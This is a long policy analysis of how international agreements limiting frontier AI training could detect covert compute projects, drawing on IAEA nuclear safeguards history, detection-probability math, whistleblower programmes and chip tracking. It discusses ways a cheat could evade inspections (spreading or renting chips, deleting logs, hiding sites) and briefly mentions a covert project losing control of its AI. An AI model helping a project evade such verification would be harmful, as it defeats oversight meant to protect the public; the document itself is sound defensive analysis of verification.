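| Annual fall in compute needed | Requirement after three years | Time on 20,000 H100e | Time on 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^27 FLOP | 4 years | 9.5 months |
| Factor of 1.44 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 16 months | 3 months |
| Factor of 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 54 days | 11 days |
| Factor of 10 | 10^24 | 35 hours | 7 hours |

At a factor of 1.44, three years would bring as much progress as one year does now. MIRI guesses that progress would slow to this rate if the top researchers stopped. A factor of 10 illustrates what might happen if AI systems greatly accelerated research.

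Epoch AI quotes Amodei as saying that every frontier company regularly discovers improvements worth a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. Three gains of 1.2 and one of 2 in the same year would multiply to about 3.5. A single gain of 10 would equal about two years of normal progress. Labs do not publish their internal rates of improvement, so an inspector would struggle to tell which row of the table is most accurate.

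Algorithmic progress also makes long training times misleading. With today's methods, 20,000 H100e would need four years for a 10^27 FLOP training run. If methods improve by a factor of three each year, a project that waits 16 months to start will need less than a quarter of the compute for the same result and will finish 11 months after starting. The total is 27 months, almost two years less than an inspector would estimate from today's methods.

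If the compute requirement keeps falling at the same rate, then in about seven years 16 H100s running for two years could train a model as capable as one that takes 10^27 FLOP today. Astral Codex Ten argues that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, agreements that do not depend on trust become impossible, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. Seven years may be too short an estimate, since methods that work only at large scale would help little on 16 chips. At a third of the present rate of progress, it would take 21 years.

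### Whether declared projects grow or stand still

Suppose a covert project has the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips and the largest declared run is 2 × 10^27 FLOP. If declared projects freeze at that level, the covert project can match their compute in 19 months, and any better algorithms it finds or copies will let it match their models sooner.

If the largest declared run instead grows fourfold each year, it will reach 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP after three years. That is 34 times the 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP the covert project could perform in total over the same period. Published algorithms would narrow this gap only if regulators had banned declared projects from using them.

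How reassuring that lead is depends on the danger. Stronger declared systems might help a government defend itself against a rival's weapons or cyberattacks, but they might be less help if the covert project lost control of its own AI, or if AI above a certain level made it possible to cause catastrophic harm before anyone could respond.

Forethought also points out that as compute accumulates during the 2030s, more companies and countries will have enough to start a dangerously fast intelligence explosion. An inspector would then have to worry about cheating on more declared clusters, even as hidden compute became a smaller share of the total.

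### How advanced AI is when restraint begins

The AI Futures Project considers covert projects much more worrying if a deal begins deep into an intelligence explosion. In its scenario, restraint begins about a year before AI can fully automate the coding involved in AI research, and the group thinks an earlier start would be even better.

Suppose the leading labs are a year away from a dangerous capability when restraint begins. With the slowdown of 14, a covert project starting from the same level would need 14 years to get there. If the labs are three months away, it would need three and a half years. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median estimate for when AI research would be fully automated. On that forecast, a deal made now would leave two years of work at the labs' pace, or 28 years at the covert project's. A deal made in September 2028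 would leave the covert project only three and a half years away.

The AI Futures Project built this model for an intelligence explosion, and these figures extend it to the years before one. They also assume that the covert project has a thirtieth of a leading lab's compute, but its share could be larger today. If a leading lab now does its research on 6.6 million H100e and a covert project gathers all 660,000 smuggled H100e, the project would have a tenth of the lab's compute. It would then be slower by a factor of six, and two years of the lab's work would take it 12 years instead of 28. A steady supply of new algorithms from outside would shorten that further.

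## What the search for undeclared nuclear facilities shows

A covert project might need months or more than a decade to build dangerous AI, so it matters how quickly inspectors would find it. Nobody has searched for undeclared AI clusters under an international agreement. The closest precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which for half a century has checked whether governments are secretly using nuclear material for weapons.

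### Accounting for declared material

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970. It obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the IAEA's term for its inspections and accounting. The standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, dates from 1972. *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the text, which makes bookkeeping the main tool. A government divides its nuclear plants into areas and records all the material that enters and leaves each one. Inspectors then measure what is there and calculate:

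**material unaccounted for = book inventory − physical inventory**

If a store held 500 kilograms of uranium at the last count, received 120 and shipped 100, the records should show 520. If inspectors measure 517, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. The IAEA has to state the margin of error with the result, because no measurement of bulk material is exact. Cameras and seals cover the time between visits.

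The IAEA looks for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (the isotope used in weapons) in highly enriched uranium. INFCIRC/153 also defines a common unit, the "effective kilogram", much as analysts use H100e for chips. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A hundred kilograms at 60% therefore count as 36 effective kilograms, and the same weight at 5% counts as 0.25.

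The agreement covers "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities", and its drafters rejected a proposal to restrict inspections to what a government had reported. The IAEA could also request a special inspection at an undeclared location. For twenty years, however, inspectors checked declared plants one by one and did not look for others.

Iraq exposed the weakness of this approach. Inspectors regularly visited its declared research reactors near Baghdad and correctly found the declared fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the same research centre. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they found the equipment with help from defectors and American intelligence. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence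 and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, write that safeguards had largely missed the programme.

That December, Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told its governing board that inspectors could not search a whole country blindly and needed information about where to look. He was willing to take it from intelligence services as long as his staff examined it critically.

### What the Additional Protocol added

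The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the Model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, in May 1997. A government that adopts it has 180 days to describe every building on each of its nuclear sites, with a map. It must also declare:

- uranium mines and their capacity;
- factories that make important equipment, such as the rotor tubes of centrifuges, even if they hold no nuclear material;
- research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, wherever it takes place, if the government funds, authorises or controls it;
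- its plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

The government updates most of this every year and reports its exports of listed equipment every three months. The IAEA can ask the importing country to confirm a delivery, so one government's false report may conflict with another's honest one.

Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice of a visit. If they are already inspecting a site, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. They are not allowed to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". They visit some places selectively and others to resolve a question about whether a declaration is correct and complete, in which case they usually have to give the government a chance to explain first.

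The IAEA has only a limited right to visit undeclared places. It can choose any location in the country, but only to take environmental samples. Inspectors may look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples don't resolve the question. A government that says it cannot provide access must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA at adjacent locations or by other means. A government can also ask for managed access, which lets it protect commercial or weapons-related secrets as long as inspectors can still resolve their question.

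In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and a laboratory analyses the dust (Congressional Research Service, 2017). Nuclear work sheds tiny particles that are hard to remove. A particle of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across contains around ten billion uranium atoms, enough for a laboratory to measure the share of uranium-235, which is 0.7% in natural uranium. If a building was declared to handle only natural uranium, a particle with 60% uranium-235 would show either that the declaration was incomplete or that someone had brought in contaminated equipment. The Protocol also provides for sampling over wide areas, but only after the Board has approved the method.

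### What the "broader conclusion" means

When the IAEA has enough information about a country with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, it can conclude that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". It must reach this "broader conclusion" again each year. In 2024 it did so for 75 of the 137 countries with both agreements in force. For another 61, it could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful activities, because it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared. The European Union reported in June 2026, almost three decades after the Protocol was introduced, that the number of countries with the broader conclusion was still 75, with 63 under evaluation.

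The IAEA's broader conclusion depends on two findings. Inspectors must see no sign that anyone has diverted declared material and, in the words of an IAEA (2025) report, "no indications of undeclared nuclear material and activities". The second finding leaves open the possibility that such activities exist. Its value, like that of a clean audit of declared clusters, depends on how likely inspectors were to notice a secret programme, and the IAEA doesn't state that probability with its conclusion.

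The absence of the broader conclusion is not an accusation either. In most cases the IAEA simply has not finished its evaluation.

### How secret programmes came to light

**North Korea** gave the IAEA its first declaration in 1992. It said that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, in 1990. Inspectors took samples and used radioactive decay to check the date. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, gradually turns into americium-241, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then starts to build up again, so the ratio of the two works as a clock:

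**years since separation ≈ 20.6 × ln(1 + americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241)**

Ten americium atoms for every hundred plutonium-241 atoms would mean that the plutonium was separated about two years earlier. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, in different years. The IAEA then used satellite images from American intelligence to identify two undeclared sites where waste might show how much plutonium there was. North Korea refused access, and in April 1993 the IAEA Board reported the country to the Security Council. Inspectors had proved that North Korea's declaration was wrong but could not determine the true amount of plutonium.

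**South Africa** built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991. The IAEA's members asked inspectors to verify that its declared stock was complete. Inspectors therefore had to work out from old operating records how much enriched uranium the country had ever made. They could use a simple balance:

**uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste**

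Suppose a plant processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contain about 710 kilograms of uranium-235. If it left 99 tonnes of waste with a uranium-235 content of 0.45%, the waste contains about 445 kilograms and the product must contain the other 265. If the waste content was actually 0.43%, the product contains 20 kilograms more, which is most of the amount needed for a bomb. South Africa's government revealed its past weapons programme in 1993 and opened its records and sites. The IAEA eventually found the declared stock consistent with the records. The South African case is the best precedent for tracing chips that companies bought years before an agreement, but it required a government that wanted inspectors to succeed.

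An exiled opposition group made Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz public in August 2002. The rules that applied to Iran at the time required a government to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so Iran could build most of it without telling anyone. A later rule, modified Code 3.1, requires notice as soon as a government decides to build. Inspectors later took samples at Natanz and at a workshop in Tehran and found enriched uranium that Iran had not declared. Some of it had probably arrived on second-hand equipment.

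Western intelligence services discovered Iran's second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran told the IAEA about it in September 2009, a few days before the United States, Britain and France made it public.

Sampling has been more useful for investigating past nuclear work. Iran tried to clean three undeclared locations, but the IAEA still concluded in June 2025 that they had been part of a structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s.

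In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in its eastern desert. The IAEA had not known about it. The United States shared its intelligence the following April, and inspectors who visited in June found uranium particles even though Syria had cleared the site. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. Syria had a standard safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol.

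### A biological programme with thousands of staff

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards greatly expanded its work on biological weapons. Much of this work took place within Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made medicines and vaccines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. Western governments became suspicious in 1979, when anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the convention gave nobody a right to inspect.

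Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. A senior manager, Ken Alibek, went to the United States three years later and provided much more detail.

The Soviet programme ran for about 16 years before it produced an important defector, so a large covert AI project might also stay secret for years. If 30,000 people knew about the programme, the rate was one important defector per roughly 480,000 person-years. At that rate, an AI project with 500 staff would have only a 0.5% chance of producing one in five years. But most Soviet staff knew only a small part of the programme and could not travel abroad. If only 500 of them knew enough to expose it, the same calculation gives the AI project a chance of about 27%. An inspector cannot determine from a single case which rate is more realistic.

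### Who found the first lead

| Programme | First lead | Approximate time hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, uranium enrichment | Defectors and intelligence, after a war | 9 years |
| North Korea, plutonium | Samples taken by inspectors | 3 years |
| South Africa, weapons | Satellite images of a test site in 1977; government confirmation in 1993 | Several years before suspicion, about 20 before confirmation |
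| Iran, Natanz | Exiled opposition group | 2 years of construction, after much longer secret research |
| Iran, Fordow | Intelligence | 3 years |
| Syria, reactor | Intelligence | 6 years |
| Soviet Union, biological weapons | Defector | 16 years |

Intelligence services or informants provided the first lead in six of the seven cases, and routine inspection did in one. South Africa and the Soviet Union were not under inspection at the time, but intelligence services or informants still came first in four of the other five cases. In the North Korean case, the discrepancy came from a site the government had declared.

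This record understates what routine inspection achieves. If inspectors watch declared plants closely, a government that wants a bomb has to build separate ones, which cost more and which intelligence services may detect. Inspectors also turned leads into evidence in Iran and Syria. However, the record is also biased towards successful detection, because it omits any programme that nobody has discovered.

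A project with 100,000 H100e could finish a 10^27 FLOP run in under a year, so detection at the speed of most nuclear cases would come too late to stop it. A project on Plan A's slower timetable would need well over a decade, so it would be much more likely to be discovered before it finished.

### Iraq before the 2003 war

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 with the right to enter any site and interview anyone. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. It had also acknowledged that even with these powers it could not prove that no such programme existed. The inspectors failed to persuade the United States, which invaded with its allies that month. The allies' own searches later found no active nuclear programme either.

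Part of the difficulty was that Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991 without keeping adequate records. It could not account for the missing quantities, and its critics assumed it still had them. A country that had scrapped 50,000 AI chips without witnesses would have the same problem.

Observers with different starting beliefs also draw different conclusions from the same inspections. Suppose inspectors have an 80% chance of finding a programme if one exists, and they find nothing. An observer who initially put the chance of a programme at 10% would lower it to about 2%. A government that started at 90% would still put it at 64%. If that government also believed the other side was so good at hiding that inspectors had only a 30% chance of finding a programme, it would end at 86%. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume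 that the other is hiding chips, which would make both more like the government that started at 90%.

### Iran in late 2026

Iran signed the Additional Protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force. It has applied the Protocol voluntarily at times, most recently under the 2015 nuclear deal until February 2021. In June 2025, Iran had 440 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026). With further enrichment, that amount would be enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's measure.

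On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined in. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report in which the IAEA says it still doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Inspectors therefore still cannot verify anything about the plant, even though Iran has declared it.

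Access improved briefly after an agreement in Cairo in September 2025, and Iran let inspectors visit almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran (IAEA, 2025). But in February 2026 Iran wrote that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). A second war began on 28 February, and the IAEA stopped its verification work under the agreement (Institute for Science and International Security, 2026). In June the IAEA expected to return under an interim deal between Iran and the United States, but Tehran said inspectors would have to wait for a final deal (AP, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026). IAEA director general Rafael Grossi was still asking for immediate access in October (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

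As of 19 November, inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, quotes four Western governments as saying that the IAEA had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. Inspectors would now have to find the material and measure it again rather than update a known stock, while allowing for anything Iran had moved or produced in the meantime.

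A register of AI chips could also become outdated if a country suspended inspections, and chips are easier to move than uranium. Iran's objection applies to compute too. Both the MIRI draft and Plan A allow for destroying a violator's data centres, so a government might see the inspectors' list of locations as a list of targets. Even an honest government would then have a reason not to declare some of its chips.

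### Where compute is easier to track

Allison and Herzog argue that nuclear monitoring worked in the past because weapons material is hard to obtain and large nuclear plants are easy to see. The final assembly of a bomb can happen in a small laboratory, so inspectors concentrate on the material. AI inspectors would have a similar reason to concentrate on chips, since they can't see from outside whether someone is writing training code.

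Chip production is more concentrated than the nuclear supply chain has ever been. Many countries mine uranium, and a skilled engineering industry can make centrifuges. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. No comparable network could supply a secret factory for frontier chips today, because the factory would need machines that only ASML makes.

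Inspectors can also count chips exactly and check their serial numbers, whereas their measurements of plutonium have some error. A large plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel may process 8 tonnes of it a year, so a 1% error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The uncertainty about chips comes from missing records and unknown locations, which inspectors can largely avoid for new chips.

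Large AI training sites are also easier to detect than enrichment plants because they use far more electricity. A modern centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year needs only about 100 kilowatts, while a site with 100,000 H100e needs a thousand times as much. The plant's power use is closer to that of a cluster of 100 H100e, which has no distinctive outward sign. Intelligence services have nevertheless found enrichment plants, which suggests that human sources and purchasing records can reveal sites that satellites would miss.

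### Where compute is harder to track

Training leaves nothing like the uranium particles that inspectors found in Iran, so nobody could take a sample from an empty building and prove that a cluster had trained a model there twenty years earlier. A chip used in a forbidden run last year looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. The evidence is logs, data and the model itself, all of which an operator can delete or move. An inspector therefore needs to arrive during the run, have a recording device already in place or find the trained model.

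Possessing chips is also much weaker evidence of wrongdoing than possessing highly enriched uranium. The European Union says Iran's stock of it has "no credible civilian justification". Nearly all AI chips have an ordinary commercial use, so if an inspector finds 5,000 undeclared ones, a company may simply have been careless about declaring them. Biopreparat is a closer comparison here than a nuclear plant, since it used similar equipment for medicines and for weapons.

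A covert project can spread chips across several sites, or rent them, more easily than it can do the same with enrichment capacity. A country that enriches uranium at ten small plants still has to bring the material together to make a bomb, and one that hires a foreign plant has to ship uranium there and back. Sites that train an AI model together exchange only data, and a customer can rent a cluster without moving any chips.

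The amount that matters also changes much faster for compute than for uranium. A significant quantity of uranium has stayed the same for decades, whereas algorithmic progress, by Scher and colleagues' figure, cuts the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. Allison and Herzog observe that detection has tended to improve in bursts after crises. The Additional Protocol came six years after the discovery of Iraq's programme. Over six years of threefold progress, the compute needed for a dangerous model would fall by a factor of 729.

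Models can also be copied. If someone steals 25 kilograms of uranium, an inventory will eventually reveal the loss. When someone steals a model by copying it, the original stays on the owner's servers, so an inventory cannot reveal the theft. A bomb programme must produce new material for each weapon, while a covert project can run copies of one trained model on as many chips as it has.

### Which provisions carry over

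| Additional Protocol | Counterpart for compute | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of factories that make key equipment | Reports from makers of chips, memory and lithography machines | Well, because there are so few |
| Export reports and confirmation by importers | Matching shipments by serial number | Well for the first sale, less well for resale |
| Description of every building on a site | Floor plans, power supply and cooling at each data centre | Well |
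| Ten-year plans | Planned data centres and grid connections | Well, and inspectors could watch construction |
| Research controlled by the government, wherever it takes place | Training that a developer pays for or directs abroad | Useful as a definition, but hard to check |
| Access with 24 or 2 hours' notice | Visits to data centres | Well for counting chips at large sites, badly for catching a training run |
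| Managed access | Protection of model weights and customers' data | Necessary, and probably harder to negotiate |
| Environmental samples from any location | None | Inspectors would need a right to enter and look |
| Wide-area sampling | None; grid data is the nearest substitute | Poorly |

The nuclear rules on equipment and exports carry over best to AI chips. Wasil and colleagues also describe a national precedent, the US government's Blue Lantern programme, which checks buyers of American defence equipment before and after shipment. An international version could track chips through later sales, where many seem to disappear, judging by the smuggling cases.

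Two hours' notice is acceptable for an inspection that counts the chips at a large site. A site with 100,000 H100s has about 12,500 servers, and the owner could not remove them all overnight without being noticed. But an operator can stop a training run in seconds, so to find out what the chips have been doing, inspectors need records that the operator can't change.

A more serious problem is that chips have no equivalent to environmental sampling. Under the Protocol, a government can let inspectors wipe surfaces at a sensitive location without showing them much else. To check for chips, inspectors would have to look inside the building or at least measure its power use, and a government that allows wipe samples at a military base may refuse that.

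The Protocol also gives inspectors no general right to interview people, although insiders provided some of the most important leads. Wasil and colleagues suggest interviewing employees regularly, partly because a state could stop employees from contacting inspectors on their own. An agreement on compute would have to include a right to such interviews from the start.

The United States and China, which have the most to negotiate over AI, have never accepted the full Protocol. Both have versions in force, but the foreword to the model Protocol lets each nuclear-weapon state choose which measures to accept. They have gone further on chemical weapons by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory. No member used that right in the convention's first 25 years.

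## Which combination of measures would limit the likelihood of hidden training

No search finds every covert project, so no set of measures can prove that a company or country has no undeclared compute. Good measures can still make a covert project unlikely, especially a large one. If a search finds nothing, inspectors can plot, for each size, the probability that a covert project at least that large exists.

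### What it means when a search finds nothing

Let *p* be the probability of a covert project before the search and *d* the detection probability. If the search finds nothing:

**probability of a covert project = p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)**

Suppose *p* is 10%, an invented figure. An 80% chance of detection lowers the probability to about 2%, as in the Iraq example. A 50% chance lowers it to about 5%, and a 10% chance only to 9%.

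Small projects are harder to detect, so a search that finds nothing gives less reassurance about them. The next table also uses invented numbers and assumes at most one covert project. Before the search, there is a 4% chance that a project with at least 100,000 H100e exists, a 3% chance of one with between 10,000 and 100,000, and a 3% chance of one with between 1,000 and 10,000. The search has a 90% chance of finding a project in the largest group, 50% in the middle group and 10% in the smallest.

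| Covert project of at least | Probability before the search | Probability if the search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 4% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 H100e | 7% | 2% |
| 1,000 H100e | 10% | 4.9% |

More than half of the remaining 4.9% comes from the smallest group, so this search could satisfy a government worried only about very large projects but would be much less informative for one worried about projects using a few thousand chips.

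The detection probability also has to be calculated over the length of a training run. If inspectors have a 50% chance of finding a project within a year, they have only about a 25% chance of finding it within five months, roughly the time 100,000 H100e need for 10^27 FLOP. A search that finds nothing also becomes outdated, because a new project can start the day after it ends.

Allison and Herzog model the risk of secret nuclear programmes by multiplying the rate at which governments attempt them by the chance of missing each one, then adding up the result over the planning period. With a 5% chance of an attempt each year and 80% detection, the risk of an undetected programme grows by about one percentage point a year. They base their detection rate on the IAEA's aim of about 90% for significant diversions of nuclear material, and apply it to undeclared enrichment too. That seems generous,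 since intelligence services or informants provided the first lead in most known secret programmes.

### Making cheating a bad bet

Better detection also reduces the number of attempts. Parshall uses a condition from *Compliance Quantified*, a 1996 textbook on verification by Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty. A party that weighs only gains and losses will cheat if:

**chance of discovery < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)**

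A cheat receives the gain if undetected and suffers the penalty if caught. If the two are equal, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is nine times the penalty, inspectors need a 90% chance, and if it is 99 times the penalty, they need 99%. A leader who expects superintelligence to bring lasting military dominance would value that gain very highly, so a detection rate that would stop most tax fraud might not stop a covert AI project.

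With no penalty, the right-hand side equals one, and cheating is worthwhile unless discovery is certain. An unreliable penalty also weakens deterrence. If the penalty equals the gain but other governments impose it only a quarter of the time, the required chance of discovery rises from 50% to 80%. So if Davidson is right to doubt that governments would destroy a rival's data centres, inspections must be more likely to detect cheating.

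The condition applies only if the cheat is discovered early enough to lose the gain. If the cheat has already trained the model and can keep it, cheating is worthwhile whenever the chance of discovery is less than the gain divided by the penalty. A penalty smaller than the gain would then deter nobody, even if discovery were certain. An agreement therefore needs a way to stop a project quickly as well as a way to punish it later.

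Governments can also make cheating less attractive by reducing what a cheater would gain, as Plan A is meant to do by keeping declared projects far ahead. Raising the detection rate may also require relatively few extra visits, at least where inspectors can visit any site at random. By Parshall's figures, a 99% chance of discovery takes about 45% more visits than a 95% chance.

### Whether the layers fail together

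Two methods that each find 70% of covert projects will together find 91% if they fail independently, because only 9% (0.3 × 0.3) of the projects escape both. If they always miss the same projects, they will still find only 70% together.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose a government protects one project in five so well that both methods miss it, and each method finds 87.5% of the others. Each method alone then finds 70% of all projects, and together they find 79%. Adding more methods cannot raise the total above 80% if the same precautions defeat all of them.

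Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification that they consider largely independent. They think that each one, fully developed, could verify an agreement by itself. The layers cover declared and undeclared compute, but not equally well:

| Layer | What it does | Use against undeclared chips |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of their own work | New chips could stop working unless inspectors renew their approval |
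| Network taps | Devices record the data passing between chips | Only if servers come in sealed cases that need approval to run |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare measurements with the declared work | The same |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff deliberately report violations | Can expose any part of a project |
| Interviews | Staff reveal violations by accident or through inconsistent answers | Can expose any part of a project |
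| National intelligence | Agencies recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers | Can expose any part of a project, without the other side's consent |

The three technical layers need years of further work and would mostly cover equipment inspectors had already reached. For chips already hidden, inspectors would depend heavily on the three layers that involve people. All three are less effective against a government that employs only a small group of loyal, closely watched staff, so they could fail together. They are less likely to fail alongside chip accounting, which fails mainly when sales records are missing or false.

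Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, site inspections and financial audits as supplements, because a careful cheat could evade each of them. But evading them may expose the project. For example, a government that builds a data center underwater to avoid satellites may have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, and its employees could reveal the project.

### People who know about a project

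A covert training project would need staff as well as chips. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited with work on GPT-4, 529 on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 on Google's Gemini. The credits probably leave out builders, maintenance workers and suppliers' staff, who might know about an undeclared site without knowing what it was for. Accountants, lawyers and purchasing staff could also notice the site.

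If each of 300 insiders has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, and they decide independently, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will. With 20 insiders, the chance is 18%. If strict vetting reduces each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 300 insiders reports the project falls to 26%. Nobody has measured the actual reporting rate for a secret AI project.

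These figures depend on the number of people, not the number of chips at each site, so human sources may work where satellites cannot. An electrician can report a 16-chip site as easily as one with 16,000 chips. But a single small site run by a few people remains hard to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s, which is enough for much research on algorithms.

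*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from public lists of well-known whistleblowers and covering 15 industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and at least 87% acted partly for moral reasons. Money was a motive in 27% of cases, although rewards were rarely available. Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67% of them, and four received death threats.

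At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but ongoing wrongdoing with a known end date typically lasted about three years. Half of the whistleblowers also reported first to someone inside their own organisation. In a covert state project, this could alert the security service before an inspector heard anything.

The sample contains only people who spoke up and got results, so we cannot tell from it how many others kept quiet. Beri and Baker acknowledge this and add that famous cases may be unusual. Nearly three-quarters of the cases were American. An engineer in a secret Chinese or American military programme would face much greater danger than most people in the sample.

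Baker and colleagues propose addressing part of this problem by having the inspected country regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors had secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a long conversation would not identify a whistleblower. Inspectors could show employees the parts of their employer's declaration that concern their own work and ask whether anything was wrong, since someone may know a fact that contradicts the declaration without realising that it matters. Inspectors would also have to check that the employees were who they claimed to be, for instance from their publications.

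Rewards and a safe place to live would help whistleblowers come forward. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. To discourage made-up reports, an office could pay only after independently confirming a report.

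Interviews can reach people who would never volunteer information. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that the interviewee's own government could oversee the conversation to prevent misconduct, but if the project is state-run, the interviewee may fear that government. He also lists lie detectors, although scientists have not established that they are reliable. Sting operations look more useful, because if inspectors sometimes pose as buyers of undeclared chips, a dishonest broker has reason to distrust real buyers too.

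Staff movements can hint at a hidden project even if nobody talks. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI, few enough for an intelligence agency to notice when a group of specialists leave their jobs and stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected a secret American bomb programme because papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals. A halt in publishing is a weaker clue in AI, because leading labs already keep much of their work private.

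Automation will make human sources less useful. Scher expects that once AI systems can do most AI research, a covert project will need chips but few experts. Baker and colleagues think it would still need some people, including leaders and those who build and maintain the data centres. They also suggest requiring AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A covert project could remove this behaviour, but the people who removed it would know about the violation.

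*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, expects trusted human sources with direct knowledge to become more valuable as AI makes technical spying cheap and fills the world with false information. But it warns that security services may use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their sources.

### What each measure covers

The measures differ in whose permission they need and how small a project they can detect. The detectable sizes given below are rough, and several depend on how well the project is hidden.

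| Measure | Consent needed | Route narrowed | Smallest detectable size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts, confirmed by suppliers | Company and suppliers | Bought and leased chips | Thousands of chips for a very large company |
| Cloud customer reports | Provider and host country | Leased and foreign chips | Any rental above the reporting threshold, if the true customer is known |
| Public sales and ownership estimates | None | Chips missing from the total | Hundreds of thousands of H100e |
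| Factory monitoring and a chip registry | Chipmaking countries and chip owners | Diversion of new chips | Small batches, in principle |
| Satellites | None | Large hidden sites | About 10,000 H100e if undisguised; a disguised site ten times larger may escape |
| Grid data and random visits | Host country | Small sites | 16 chips on their own meter; many sites if they are behind larger meters |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Employer and host country, to work well | All routes | Depends on the number of insiders |
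| National intelligence | None | All routes | Unknown |
| Challenge inspections | Host country, by treaty | Confirming a lead | Any cluster, once inspectors know where to look |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends relying more on tracking chips than on searching for data centres, partly because a training run can be spread across many small sites. It also concludes that inspectors with enough physical access can often do without technology that isn't ready, which matters for an agreement that starts soon. For instance, they can count chips by hand and install cameras to show whether anyone removes the chips.

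### What one developer can offer alone

A company that wants others to believe it has slowed down can give an outside auditor its records of chip purchases, leases and large payments. Chip suppliers and cloud companies should confirm the figures directly to the auditor, since the company could alter any copies it passed on. The company can also let the auditor visit any of its sites, including ones it says contain no AI chips.

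Scher proposes supporting the declaration with regular signed statements in which at least five employees from different divisions confirm that no forbidden work is under way. American law already requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. Employee statements take little effort, but Scher does not expect them to stop a highly competent cheat. They would mainly make it harder for a few managers to hide a project from everyone else.

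*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) found that AI workers had no dedicated legal protection and depended on a patchwork of state laws. A company can act before the law changes by promising in its contracts not to punish anyone who reports undeclared training to the auditor, and by paying an independent office to receive the reports.

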